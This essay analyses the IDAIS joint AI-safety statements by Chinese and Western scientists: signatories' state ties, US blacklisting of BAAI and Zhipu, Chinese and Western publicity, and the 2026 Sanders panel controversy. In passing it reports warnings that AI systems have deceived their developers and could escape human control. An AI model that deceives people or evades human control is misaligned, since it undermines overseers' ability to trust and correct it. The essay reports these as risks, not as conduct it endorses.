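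### Two names on the American blacklist

The United States has put two of these institutions on its Entity List, an export blacklist. American suppliers need a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and officials refuse these licences by default.

The United States added Zhipu to its Entity List on 16 January 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) accuses the company and its subsidiaries of advancing China's military modernization through AI research. Zhang Peng had signed the Beijing statement ten months earlier, and Tang Jie had signed the Venice statement four months earlier. The United States added BAAI on 25 March 2025, a year after BAAI hosted the Beijing dialogue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses BAAI and another Beijing organization of seeking American products to support military modernization and of developing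 large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes.

The Western scientists therefore did not sign alongside people from institutions that Washington had already blacklisted. A listing also doesn't prove the accusation. A committee of officials from several departments adds an organization by majority vote if it finds reasonable cause to believe that the organization threatens American interests, and neither notice gives the underlying evidence. But the organizers can't have been surprised that BAAI was close to the state, since the handbook Heide co-wrote had called it a quasi-government organization a little over four months before the meeting.

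BAAI protested the decision in a statement quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, calling itself a "private non-profit scientific research institution" and saying that the decision had no factual basis. That description does not really contradict the handbook, because an institute can be a private non-profit in legal form and still depend largely on government money. In its defence, BAAI also pointed out that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety, according to Cheng (2025), *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, in the state-owned *China Daily*.

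This was a minor reuse of the dialogues. BAAI did not quote any foreign signatory, at least in Cheng's account, but it cited its participation as evidence of good character to answer an accusation about military work, which the dialogues had not examined. This would have benefited the institute more than the party-state. The claim was true, and an institute facing sanctions can hardly be expected to leave out facts in its favour.

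Nobody from BAAI or Zhipu signed in Shanghai four months later. The listings may have made their presence awkward for American participants, though the Entity List restricts exports and does not prohibit signing joint statements. The change of host explains their absence equally well. BAAI supplied three signatories when it hosted in Beijing, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory together supplied five in Shanghai. Zhang Peng continued to sign statements. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers eight AI companies, and he was the only one of their chief executives who had signed the statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

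*Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, interprets the listing as a double-edged effect of Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government. The same might apply to people who sign joint statements, since the ties that give their views weight in Beijing can also make them a liability in Washington.

### The same test for the other side

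Twenty-seven people from institutions outside China signed at least one of the same three statements, and some of them also had ties to governments. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was serving in a Singaporean government agency at the time, which is a closer formal tie than Fu's or Xue's. Kwok-Yan Lam runs the centre that serves as Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of California's supreme court. Sebastian Hallensleben chairs a European committee that drafts standards for AI. After the Bletchley summit, the British government engaged Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on AI safety, which Zeng Yi and Ya-Qin Zhang helped to oversee.

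That makes six out of 27, compared with 11 out of 25 on the Chinese side. Karine Perset, the OECD official, would be a seventh, but she signed only in Oxford. The gap is smaller than a reader might expect, and a broader definition of state affiliation would hardly widen it in a useful way, because counting jobs at public universities would also include Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley.

Some signatories had ties to companies rather than the state. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, advised the AI companies xAI and Scale AI. A sceptic who suspects Li Hang of signing what suits ByteDance could suspect Bowman of signing what suits Anthropic for the same reason.

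The two sides differ most in what happens to people who disagree with their government, which a list of posts doesn't show. Russell is paid by the state of California, but he can criticize the Pentagon in a newspaper without losing his job. Ong, as a serving official, presumably had less freedom than Russell. Fu may have had even less, although she had left office years before. Formal closeness to the state is therefore a poor measure of how freely someone can speak.

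Robinson, one of the Western signatories of the Venice statement, is also a former United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights. The statement doesn't mention human rights. She can't have overlooked the subject, and she had little to fear from Beijing, so she must have judged a narrow statement worth signing. The limits on what the Chinese signatories could say therefore don't fully explain the omission.

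### One side's line, the other side's authority

The most serious objection to these ties is the asymmetry argument. If Chinese scientists can sign only what Beijing tolerates, while Western scientists can sign whatever they believe, a joint statement may leave out anything Beijing would not accept. The Western signatories may believe every word of it, and readers may trust it because those signatories are independent, but the statement could still favor Beijing's official line through what it omits.

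How damaging this is depends on whether Beijing writes lines into the text or only keeps some out. There is good reason to think it keeps some out, a possibility Guest and colleagues foresaw. A government can benefit from a veto without using it, because experienced people know which subjects to avoid without being ordered to.

The evidence that Beijing adds lines to the statements is much weaker. The people from BAAI signed a statement that proposed letting international auditors judge China's domestic rules and shut the country out of global markets if it failed. Yao has also gone well beyond official language within China. Singer and colleagues quote him telling the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a major event for Chinese AI policy that premier Li Qiang attended, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Chinese scientists evidently have considerable freedom to warn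 about AI, though they have very little freedom to discuss how the police use it.

Bold proposals are only weak evidence that the Chinese signatories are independent of the state. A statement by scientists doesn't commit Beijing to anything, so a critic could argue that it loses little when Huang Tiejun supports foreign audits that it has no intention of allowing. But this argument also weakens the charge that the signatories are presenting the government's line, because a text full of proposals that the government would reject is an odd way to do that.

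The argument therefore supports the worry about omission more strongly than the worry about endorsement. It also bears on recognition, because foreign readers may see the signatories as equals even though some have much less freedom than others.

### Why the ties are also useful

Defenders of the dialogues can reply that the signatures are worth having because of these ties. Chinese researchers who have settled in California would speak more openly, but few people in Beijing would have to listen to them. According to Singer and colleagues, academics are often the main channel through which policy ideas reach China's leaders, and many of them advise senior party figures. Fu, Xue, Yao and Zeng went on to help build CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, which would have been difficult for anyone the government distrusted.

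A signature from someone constrained in what they can say can also be evidence of what the state will tolerate. When the chairman of BAAI calls for red lines, it suggests that the idea is acceptable in Beijing, or at least not dangerous to voice, which a Stanford professor's call would not. An American official deciding whether to attempt talks may find this more useful than another scientist's personal opinion.

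Guest and colleagues concluded that Chinese participants' closer ties to their government were no reason to exclude them, and noted that Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences had also been closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs.

The reply is convincing for the well-connected signatories but not for everyone on the list. A signatory's influence over the government is separate from the government's control over them. Xue has a good deal of influence, whatever limits he works under. A young researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory works under similar limits but probably can't get a minister's attention. Such a researcher may still be worth including for their technical knowledge, but their employer's connections add little to the value of their signature.

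Nathan Gardels admired the ethical weight of "disinterested scientists", but someone who defends the statements by pointing to the signatories' access to power can't also call those same people disinterested. Fu's signature is valuable because she is a former vice minister, and it would be more honest to include that in the published lists.

### Fu Ying and Bengio in Paris

An exchange in February 2025 suggests that co-signing statements with Chinese scientists did not make Bengio, at least, reluctant to contradict them. He and Fu had both signed the Beijing and Venice statements by then, and they met again on a panel at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, in front of an audience and reporters.

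BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that Fu began by thanking Bengio for his "very, very long" safety report. She said the Chinese translation was about 400 pages long and she had not finished it. She also made a dig at the name "AI Safety Institute", saying China had preferred to call its own body a network to emphasize collaboration.

Fu and Bengio disagreed mainly about open-source AI, which anyone can inspect and build on. Fu argued that openness gives people a better chance to find and fix problems, and that the secrecy of the big American companies makes people nervous. Bengio objected that criminals can also use models that anyone can download. But he conceded that safety problems were easier to find in DeepSeek, the Chinese model that had just caused a sensation, than in ChatGPT.

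Fu's own institute at Tsinghua University published another account, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). It omits the jokes about the report's length, and Fu instead praises a line in the report as "particularly thought provoking". Much of the rest explains Chinese policy, from the national AI plan of 2017 to a Chinese-led resolution at the United Nations, and blames American efforts to block China's technological progress for "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". It does report Bengio's disagreement about open source and the point he conceded.

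So Bengio remained free to contradict a co-signatory in public, and Fu's institute was willing to report that he had. The exchange offers less evidence that Fu was free to speak. She told the audience that China's rapid development of AI was "full of problems", a mild criticism, but on every disputed question in either account she took a position that her government could comfortably share. She may believe what she said, since a former diplomat can agree with her country's policy without being pressured, but an outsider can't tell whether she was.

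The argument did not end the collaboration either. Fu and Bengio both signed the Shanghai statement five months later, with Bengio taking part remotely, according to *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (古, 2025), a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

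## How Chinese institutions and media publicized the statements

Most of the Chinese publicity for the IDAIS statements came from signatories' institutes. State media published little about them until July 2025, when the Shanghai dialogue ended the day before China's flagship AI conference opened in the same city.

Journalists can cite the foreign signatures to warn readers about AI, as the signatories wanted, and an institute can cite them to raise its own prestige. The worry about legitimacy mainly concerns citing them to present China as a responsible power or to support a particular government policy.

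| Dialogue | Chinese report | Date | Names placed first | Name for the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Tsinghua AIR | Undated | Bengio, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Joint statement |
| Beijing | None found from the time | | | |
| Venice | Tsinghua AIR | 18 September 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Venice Consensus |
| Shanghai | 古, for Huanqiu | 29 July 2025 | Hinton, Yao | Shanghai Consensus |
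| London | Tsinghua AIR | 27 May 2026 | Bengio, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Consensus statement |
| London | Tsinghua IIIS | 3 June 2026 | Yao, Bengio, Ya-Qin Zhang | London Declaration |

### Institutes promoting their own people

Zhang's institute published the Venice statement under different English and Chinese headlines on the same day. Tsinghua AIR's English version, *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), used the organizers' own headline, which attributed the call for cooperation to "Western and Chinese scientists". The Chinese headline attributed it to Bengio, Yao and Zhang, two of whom work at Tsinghua, and left out Stuart Russell, who was equally a convener. The Chinese article also opened with Zhang, whereas the English one named him last of the four.

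The institute's list of signatories to the Oxford statement put five people ahead of Russell. Four of them were Chinese, including Zhang Hongjiang, whom the list described as a visiting professor at the institute. After the London statement, Yao's institute put Yao first and used the headline "Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration".

The institute is clearly using foreign names for prestige, but this is fairly harmless. University press offices everywhere mention their own staff first, and Berkeley's would presumably do the same with Russell. On the institute's website, the Venice article appears between news of a joint research centre with ByteDance and a lecture by the founder of the robot maker Boston Dynamics. The organizers may also have influenced the wording, because the institute took its Chinese article from the Safe AI Forum's account on WeChat,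 a Chinese messaging app where many organizations publish news.

On the same pages, Tsinghua AIR also printed the complete Oxford, Venice and London statements in Chinese and English, including the Venice proposal that countries could lose access to markets if they ignored global safety standards. This suggests the institute wanted to spread the warning, not only to be seen with famous foreigners. None of its three articles praises the Chinese government or connects the statement to a government policy, and neither does the article from Yao's institute.

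### Little interest from national media

A handful of searches in Chinese found no report from the time on the Beijing statement by the official news agency Xinhua, the party newspaper *People's Daily*, the state broadcaster CCTV or *Science and Technology Daily*. They also found nothing from BAAI, the quasi-government institute that co-hosted the meeting. Yet this should have been the easiest statement for the party-state to exploit, because the scientists met in the capital with a quasi-government co-host and presented their text to senior officials. Searches for coverage of the Shanghai statement by the same four outlets also found nothing, and a briefer search found no state media report on the London statement.

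These absences are not proof, because search engines cover Chinese websites unevenly and BAAI may well have published something on its own site. But copies of a prominent *People's Daily* article would probably have turned up, since other Chinese sites routinely republish its reports. Beijing therefore seems not to have run a national publicity campaign around the statements.

That could be because officials saw little propaganda value in a text that proposed letting foreign auditors judge China's rules, or because nobody in charge of the news thought the meeting was important.

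State media do publicize appeals from scientific bodies when the wording suits the government. On 16 April 2026, the day before the London dialogue began, China Daily reported on an AI governance initiative by scientific and technological associations. The associations said China had "consistently advocated balancing development and security", which is the government's standard formula. They also called for respect for differences in countries' "social systems and development paths", a phrase that Chinese diplomats often use to deflect criticism of one-party rule. No IDAIS statement contains anything similar. Because the government can get such support from scientific associations, it has less need to reinterpret the IDAIS statements to suit itself, although the associations can't offer the prestige of Bengio and Hinton.

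### From "consensus statement" to "Consensus"

Chinese readers see grander names for these texts than the originals use. In English, the titles of the Beijing and Venice texts are each "Consensus Statement" followed by the subject. The organizers' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, also calls the Shanghai text a consensus statement. The London original never uses the word "declaration".

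The Chinese translation called the Venice text the "IDAIS Venice Consensus" and changed its reference to the "IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement" to the "IDAIS Beijing Consensus". Tsinghua AIR labelled this the official Chinese translation in an article taken from the organizers' WeChat account. The grander name therefore probably came from the organizers or their translator, and there is no sign that a propaganda office invented it. The name is also natural in Chinese, where *gongshi* ("consensus") is a common title for whatever a meeting has agreed.

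Without "IDAIS", though, the short names are easy to misunderstand. "Beijing Consensus" was already a label for China's model of state-led economic development, as opposed to the free-market "Washington Consensus". "Shanghai Consensus" is easy to confuse with the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance*, a government-backed text from the summer of 2024 that promotes AI development as well as safety. Someone who vaguely remembers that Hinton signed a Shanghai document about AI could easily think he signed the declaration.

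The name "London Declaration" makes a statement by scientists sound official, like the Bletchley Declaration. Yao's institute used the name in an English article, so it wasn't a product of translation. But a week earlier, Zhang's institute at the same university had called the text a "consensus statement" in Chinese, which suggests that nobody was coordinating the names. Concordia AI, which is not a state body, also used a grand name in English, the "Shanghai Consensus." These names add a little recognition by making private scientists look like delegates, but they don't make the texts seem to endorse anything the government does.

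### Fu Ying: "broadly aligned"

Fu (2025), one of the signatories, made the clearest attempt to connect the scientists' agreement with government policy. *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, her English essay on the website of her centre at Tsinghua, lists China's official contributions to AI governance, such as launching its Global AI Governance Initiative and signing the Bletchley Declaration. Immediately afterwards, she writes that leading figures in Chinese science and technology are in close contact with their international peers and "are broadly aligned in their thinking on AI safety".

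Fu doesn't mention IDAIS, but the Beijing and Venice statements, which she had signed, are probably the best evidence for her claim. The claim is true of the dangers those statements describe. But because it comes straight after the list of policies, a reader could easily conclude, without support from the statements, that the foreign scientists also agree with the policies.

She writes that China has two levels of concern about AI safety, the problems that existing applications cause and the risks of future AI. She then stretches the idea of safety by adding a third, "geopolitical interference", by which she mainly means American policy towards China. On this view, an export control on chips is a threat to safety as well as a trade dispute, so anyone who cares about safety has a reason to oppose it.

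The Venice statement partly supports this, since it called for keeping safety separate from the competition over AI, and Fu's title makes a similar appeal. But the Venice signatories blamed nobody for the competition, while Fu blames Washington and does not criticize Beijing's part in it.

Fu's essay therefore presents China as a responsible power and supports specific policies, using the scientists' agreement as part of its argument. It is still a mild example because Fu does not cite any foreign signatures. Former officials of many countries also defend their governments in articles, and readers who know her career will take that into account.

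### The week of the World AI Conference

The risk of confusion was greatest in Shanghai, where Hinton, Yao, Bengio and Russell took part in both the dialogue and the World AI Conference (WAIC). Because the two events were held so close together, news about the scientists' statement would appear alongside news about the government's plans.

An article about the statement on Huanqiu, the website of the state-owned *Global Times*, did not mention the conference, premier Li Qiang's speech or the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Its headline named Hinton and Yao first, as the organizers' English headline did, and took its message about keeping advanced AI aligned and under human control from the subtitle of the statement's Chinese version. The only obvious deference to a local institution was in the list of hosts, which put Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute ahead of the Safe AI Forum.

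The article mainly warned readers that AI systems had already deceived their developers and that more advanced ones might escape human control. It compared the Beijing red lines to the *jinguzhou*, the spell in the novel *Journey to the West* that tightens a band around the Monkey King's head when he misbehaves. But it left out all three of the Shanghai recommendations, including the international body that would help to verify red lines. The omission may simply reflect the article's short length, though it spared the government an awkward question about whether China would submit to such verification.

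古 also wrongly described the statement as the first call on governments and researchers to ensure alignment and human control. The Oxford signatories had asked for both in 2023. Jin (2025) had made nearly the same mistake a day earlier in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, published by Yicai, a financial news outlet based in Shanghai. Both reporters may have worked from the same press release.

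Jin's article did merge the two events, stating that the scientists had formulated the Shanghai Consensus during the conference, although they had finished it beforehand. The rest of the article was an interview with Yao, who thought Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for governing AI safety. In this setting, the statement looked like an achievement of the conference and an advertisement for the city. On the same day, however, Yicai published *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025), which put the dialogue before the conference and was mostly about Hinton's warnings. The mistake in the first article therefore looks like carelessness rather than editorial policy.

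*WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (宋 and 陈, 2025), a report on the conference in the industry newspaper *China Electronics News*, says Hinton warned that AI systems are rapidly approaching human intelligence and may surpass it. In Chinese, this phrase differs by one character from the one that Huanqiu attributed to the Shanghai statement, but the newspaper's report never mentions the statement. Hinton may have repeated the text in his speech, or the reporters may have taken the words from a press release. Either way, the newspaper presented a warning that Chinese and foreign scientists had agreed on as one man's remark at a government conference. The same page reported that China wanted to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. A hurried reader could confuse this with Hinton's different proposal for an international community of AI safety institutes that would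 work out how to build AI with no wish to take control from humans.

### Famous faces and official plans

The city government publicized the scientists' visit more than their statement. On 24 July, during the dialogue, Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, met Hinton and other experts. The Shanghai Municipal Government's English news item, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), presented them as conference guests who had "praised the city's progress" on innovation, industry and AI governance, and did not mention IDAIS. According to Concordia AI, the official account of the meeting also had the guests stressing that progress "must be balanced with safety", but the English item left this out.

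The city kept publishing pictures of the scientists after the conference. Shanghai Municipal Government's *What can we learn from AI empowerment* (2025) displayed pictures of Hinton, Yao, Bengio and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, beneath a message about the value of international cooperation. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) included a photograph, supplied by a district government, of Hinton talking with Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory had co-hosted the dialogue. Such pictures suggest that the world's leading scientists take Shanghai seriously, and they also help Zhou's laboratory.

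Publicity for the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, a set of voluntary promises by Chinese companies, came closest to using these names to promote a specific policy. The ministry research body CAICT and several partners released the framework on 26 July at a session organized by the safety association CnAISDA. A report reposted by 安全内参, a Chinese cybersecurity news site, begins its list of participants with Hinton, Yao, Bengio and the American computer scientist David Patterson. It then claims, without naming anyone, that international colleagues at the conference "highly praised" China's efforts to get leading companies to make such promises. Three of those four had just signed the Shanghai statement, so readers might well assume that they were among the colleagues who praised China's efforts.

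汪 (2025) published an almost identical account, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, on the technology site IT Home, but without the sentence about foreign praise. It kept the closing promise to contribute "Chinese wisdom and Chinese strength" to AI safety.

None of this publicity depended on the Shanghai statement. Hinton could have spoken at the conference, met Chen and appeared in the same photographs without IDAIS, and the sources that made most use of his name did not mention what he had signed. The government's gain from his presence is therefore mostly a drawback of attending WAIC, which was a separate decision. The dialogue may still have contributed if it helped persuade him to visit China, apparently for the first time. Organizers could separate the dialogue from WAIC by holding it in another week, though they might lose some participants.

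At least one state newspaper omitted the statement from a story to which it was directly relevant. China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025) reported that experts at WAIC had "reached a consensus" on working together to govern AI. Its examples were a map of AI rules by law professors, a forum for the BRICS group of large emerging economies, and a weather-warning system that China had donated to Djibouti and Mongolia. The statement, signed by Hinton, Bengio and Yao, would have been much better evidence of a consensus.

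The pattern was similar a year later. *Science and Technology Daily*, run by China's science ministry, covered a forum at the 2026 conference that the same ministry had backed. *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (龙 and 王, 2026) quotes a video speech in which Bengio told all countries to recognize the misuse of AI as a security challenge shared by humanity. This is very close to the opening of the London statement, which he had signed three months earlier, but the article doesn't mention London or IDAIS. Another foreign speaker, Sören Mindermann, recommended removing dangerous knowledge about pandemics from training data and checking users' identities, both of which resemble proposals in the London text.

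The newspaper also printed Bengio's warning that AI would be very dangerous if it served only the interests of a small group. Chinese readers may have thought of Silicon Valley, but the warning as worded could also apply to a ruling party.

Meanwhile, official language had moved close to the scientists'. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) calls on countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", wording similar to the 2025 IDAIS statement from Shanghai. But Li had expressed the same idea in his 2025 speech, and Xue Lan's committee had done so years earlier, so officials had no need to borrow it from IDAIS. They also found other partners for the cooperation organization that Li had proposed. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports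 that 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The accompanying photograph shows foreign minister Wang Yi with the secretary-general of the United Nations, whose presence helps such a project more than a computer scientist's signature would.

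## How the West publicized the statements, and the reaction in Washington

Outside China, too, the organizers and hosts of the dialogues wrote much of the publicity themselves. They publicized both the danger the scientists described and the fact that Chinese and Western scientists agreed about it, though they did not always put the same one first.

In 2023 CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, publicized the Oxford statement with a headline about scientists "from China and the West" proposing a joint strategy. FAR.AI's headline for the Beijing statement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, mentioned cooperation but not China. Its Venice headline, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, emphasized the danger. But the organizers also had another headline for Venice, which Tsinghua AIR reprinted in English, crediting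 "Western and Chinese scientists".

The agreement between Western and Chinese scientists was probably more newsworthy than the warning itself. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been warning the public about AI since 2023, so the news was that the chairman of a research institute in Beijing had given the same warning.

FAR.AI's two announcements didn't explain how close some of the Chinese signatories were to the state. Both introduced Xue Lan as a Tsinghua professor and left out his role as a government adviser. The Beijing announcement gave Huang Tiejun's and Zhang Hongjiang's posts at BAAI but didn't mention that the government funds it. Neither announcement mentioned Fu Ying, the former vice minister. Western participants got equally short introductions, so the omissions look like ordinary press-release brevity rather than concealment. Still, a reader would have thought the Chinese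 side consisted of professors and a few technology executives.

The announcements mention the Chinese government only to report its approval. FAR.AI wrote that in Beijing senior officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but did not name them or report what they intended to do. After the Venice meeting, the organizers quoted Ya-Qin Zhang's remark that China's government was among those using the texts. FAR.AI and the organizers presumably meant this as proof that the statements had some effect, but an opponent could quote the same lines as proof that Beijing likes them.

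Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, promoted the agreement in its magazine, *Noema*. He opened with the manifesto against nuclear weapons that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued in 1955, and wrote of the "historic significance" of a "first-ever consensus" between scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. A few paragraphs earlier, he had called Venice the most substantive consensus so far, which is more accurate because the Oxford and Beijing meetings had each produced one.

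Gardels also saw the opposing sides as the scientists who invented the technology and fear it, and the people who are scaling it up for profit or for purposes of their own, driven by Big Tech's money and by national security worries "in both East and West". This division makes Andrew Yao and Bengio allies. A reader who accepts it has little reason to ask which of the scientists work for a government, and Gardels did not mention who employs them. Many people in Washington see the sides as America and China, so for them a Chinese scientist's employer is one of the first things to ask about.

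### Two signatories on a screen in the Capitol

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont hosted a public discussion at the US Capitol about whether AI could escape human control. His guests included Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The other two guests, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, had both signed the Beijing and Venice statements.

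Xue and Zeng took part by video from China, where it was already 7 a.m. on 30 April, so Chinese accounts date the event a day later, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) shows. Some American readers could easily have thought the two men had flown in. Even Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*, a fairly neutral article, describes them as "on stage" with Sanders.

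The discussion lasted about 75 minutes, and anyone could watch it online. The people in the room were mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

Sanders was more open about his guests' official ties than FAR.AI had been. *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, a transcript published by the China newsletter Pekingnology, shows that he introduced Xue as the chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance and Zeng as one of its members. He did not add that the committee answers to a ministry. He also mentioned that Xue was a senior fellow at Brookings, a Washington think tank, which complicates the view of Xue as a representative of Beijing.

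Sanders also relied on Yao's reputation, much as Chinese institutions can gain standing from foreign signatures. He quoted Yao's prediction that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, next to similar warnings from Bengio and Hinton, and asked the panel whether Yao was exaggerating when he spoke of existential risks.

None of the four guests thought the warnings were overblown. Tegmark put the risk of ending civilization "a lot higher than 20%" if companies build superintelligence without regulation, and Krueger put it above 50% if nobody acts. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence yet that anyone could keep superintelligence safe. He recalled that he, Xue and Tegmark had backed a statement calling for a halt to it. But he disagreed with Krueger about the long run because he thought a superintelligence might also turn out "super altruistic".

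Xue was more interested in diplomacy. He called the idea of an AI race between the United States and China an "inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" where the two countries could cooperate despite their rivalry. He said international efforts had so far been fragmented because the risks are uncertain, technology changes faster than rules do, and geopolitics gets in the way. He also argued that no country is safe unless all are, which is close to the Venice statement's case for treating safety as a public good.

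Sanders also asked Xue what China was doing to regulate AI. This part of the evening best supports the worry about legitimacy. Xue described a system in which the government and companies stop playing "cat and mouse" and identify risks together, and in which regulators avoid heavy punishments unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. He admitted that the system had weaknesses. Asked about children, he said that China had rules to keep online information safe for them and for society, and newer rules to ensure it was accurate and true. In Pekingnology's extracts, nobody asks the obvious follow-up question of who decides what is true, and none of the questions to Xue or Zeng concerns censorship or surveillance in China.

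The panel had the same gap as the IDAIS statements, but it was less excusable because Sanders did not need his guests to sign anything. He could have asked them about it, and they could have declined to answer.

### What the critics objected to

Many of the critics objected to the guests' presence before the panel met. Two days before the panel, Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, complained in a post that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table". Fox News quoted the post at length. Harrigan's main objection was the lack of reciprocity. Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had moved to Singapore, and he didn't see why Americans should consult a country that was shutting their companies out.

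The same article quoted a more careful critic, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. Sobolik thought Sanders's concerns about AI were overstated but respected them, and agreed that Americans should be asking about child safety and lost jobs. He objected to partnering with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in the discussion. This objection treats two professors as the party itself. It is a blunt version of the asymmetry argument and would also apply to the IDAIS statements.

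Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He compared this to asking Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president, for advice on running the American economy. He also wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. This is an objection to sharing authority, which the guests' links to Beijing made easier to put in a post. It would apply to the IDAIS proposals even if no signatory had such links, because the proposals call for an international body and for auditors who would check America's rules as well as China's.

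The *Washington Post*'s editorial board published "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". Pekingnology quotes a line in which the board noted that "two Chinese academics", Xue and Zeng, had argued for involving the United Nations in setting guardrails. Fox News called them "officials", and the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* called them "CCP-backed academics". "State-affiliated academics" would have been fair, but the term needs more explanation than fits in a headline.

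Others objected to any cooperation with China. In *Bernie the Dupe*, a column for the *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion newsletter, Butler argued that Americans should not collaborate with China on AI. He was one of the few who brought up repression, writing that the Chinese government uses its best technology to persecute minorities and monitor everybody else, so nobody should trust it as a partner. He added that the Soviet Union had often broken its arms agreements and that only credible American force had made it comply.

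This is a serious argument, but it applies to agreements that rest on trust. The Venice signatories wanted research on verification for much the same reason, and the Shanghai signatories wanted red lines that states could check. Butler could reply that Beijing would never let inspectors in. He may be right, but Washington could test that prediction by asking Beijing.

Republicans in Congress used stronger language. Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania called the panel "crazy" in an interview summarized in Fox's *McCormick Calls Sanders AI Cooperation With China Crazy*, citing Chinese espionage and theft of intellectual property. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, according to *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel* from the news aggregator Particle News. Neither source describes any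 secret that the panel might have exposed, and four people discussing published research on a public livestream had little opportunity for espionage.

Only one critic made the legitimacy objection explicitly. In Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026), Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to President Trump, wrote that the guests' presence "served to legitimize China's AI playbook". He attributed the point to "many" people without naming any. Xue had spent several minutes explaining and defending that playbook, so the objection had some basis. But Grogan didn't explain who now viewed the playbook more favourably, and he spent most of the column on data centres.

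The dispute over data centres makes the episode harder to interpret. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a federal freeze on building them, and industry groups and the White House were already attacking the plan. Even Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, had called it "idiocy". Many of the people who criticized Sanders's choice of guests would have criticized him that week anyway, though the guests gave them something new to object to.

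The articles by Fox News, Townhall, the Free Beacon and Butler do not mention IDAIS, and neither does Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, published by the conservative site the Daily Wire. These critics objected to wider contact with China and based their case against Xue and Zeng on the two men's employers and committee posts. The joint statements would have been useful to the critics because they show that eminent Western scientists had been working with both men for years. The critics either did not know about the statements or thought a senator was a better target.

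### Sanders's answer

Sanders did not dispute his guests' official ties, but replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could sit down as well. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported his reply on the afternoon of the panel, when Trump was preparing to visit Beijing. Sanders added that competing with China "does not mean that there should not be international cooperation" on making AI safe.

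This is a strong reply to the complaint about recognition. A president's state visit gives Xi far more standing than a senator's video call gives a professor, and few of Sanders's critics opposed Trump's visit. It is a weaker reply to people who object to the purpose of a meeting. Presidents meet adversaries to bargain with them, whereas Sanders had invited Xue and Zeng as experts whose advice Americans should hear. Someone could therefore support the state visit and still object to the call.

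By 14 May, Bessent was in Beijing. He told CNBC that the two governments were discussing guardrails for AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters). According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, he said the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. His position was consistent, because he thought the American government could safely discuss AI with China from a position of strength, unlike a senator who wants to slow American companies down.

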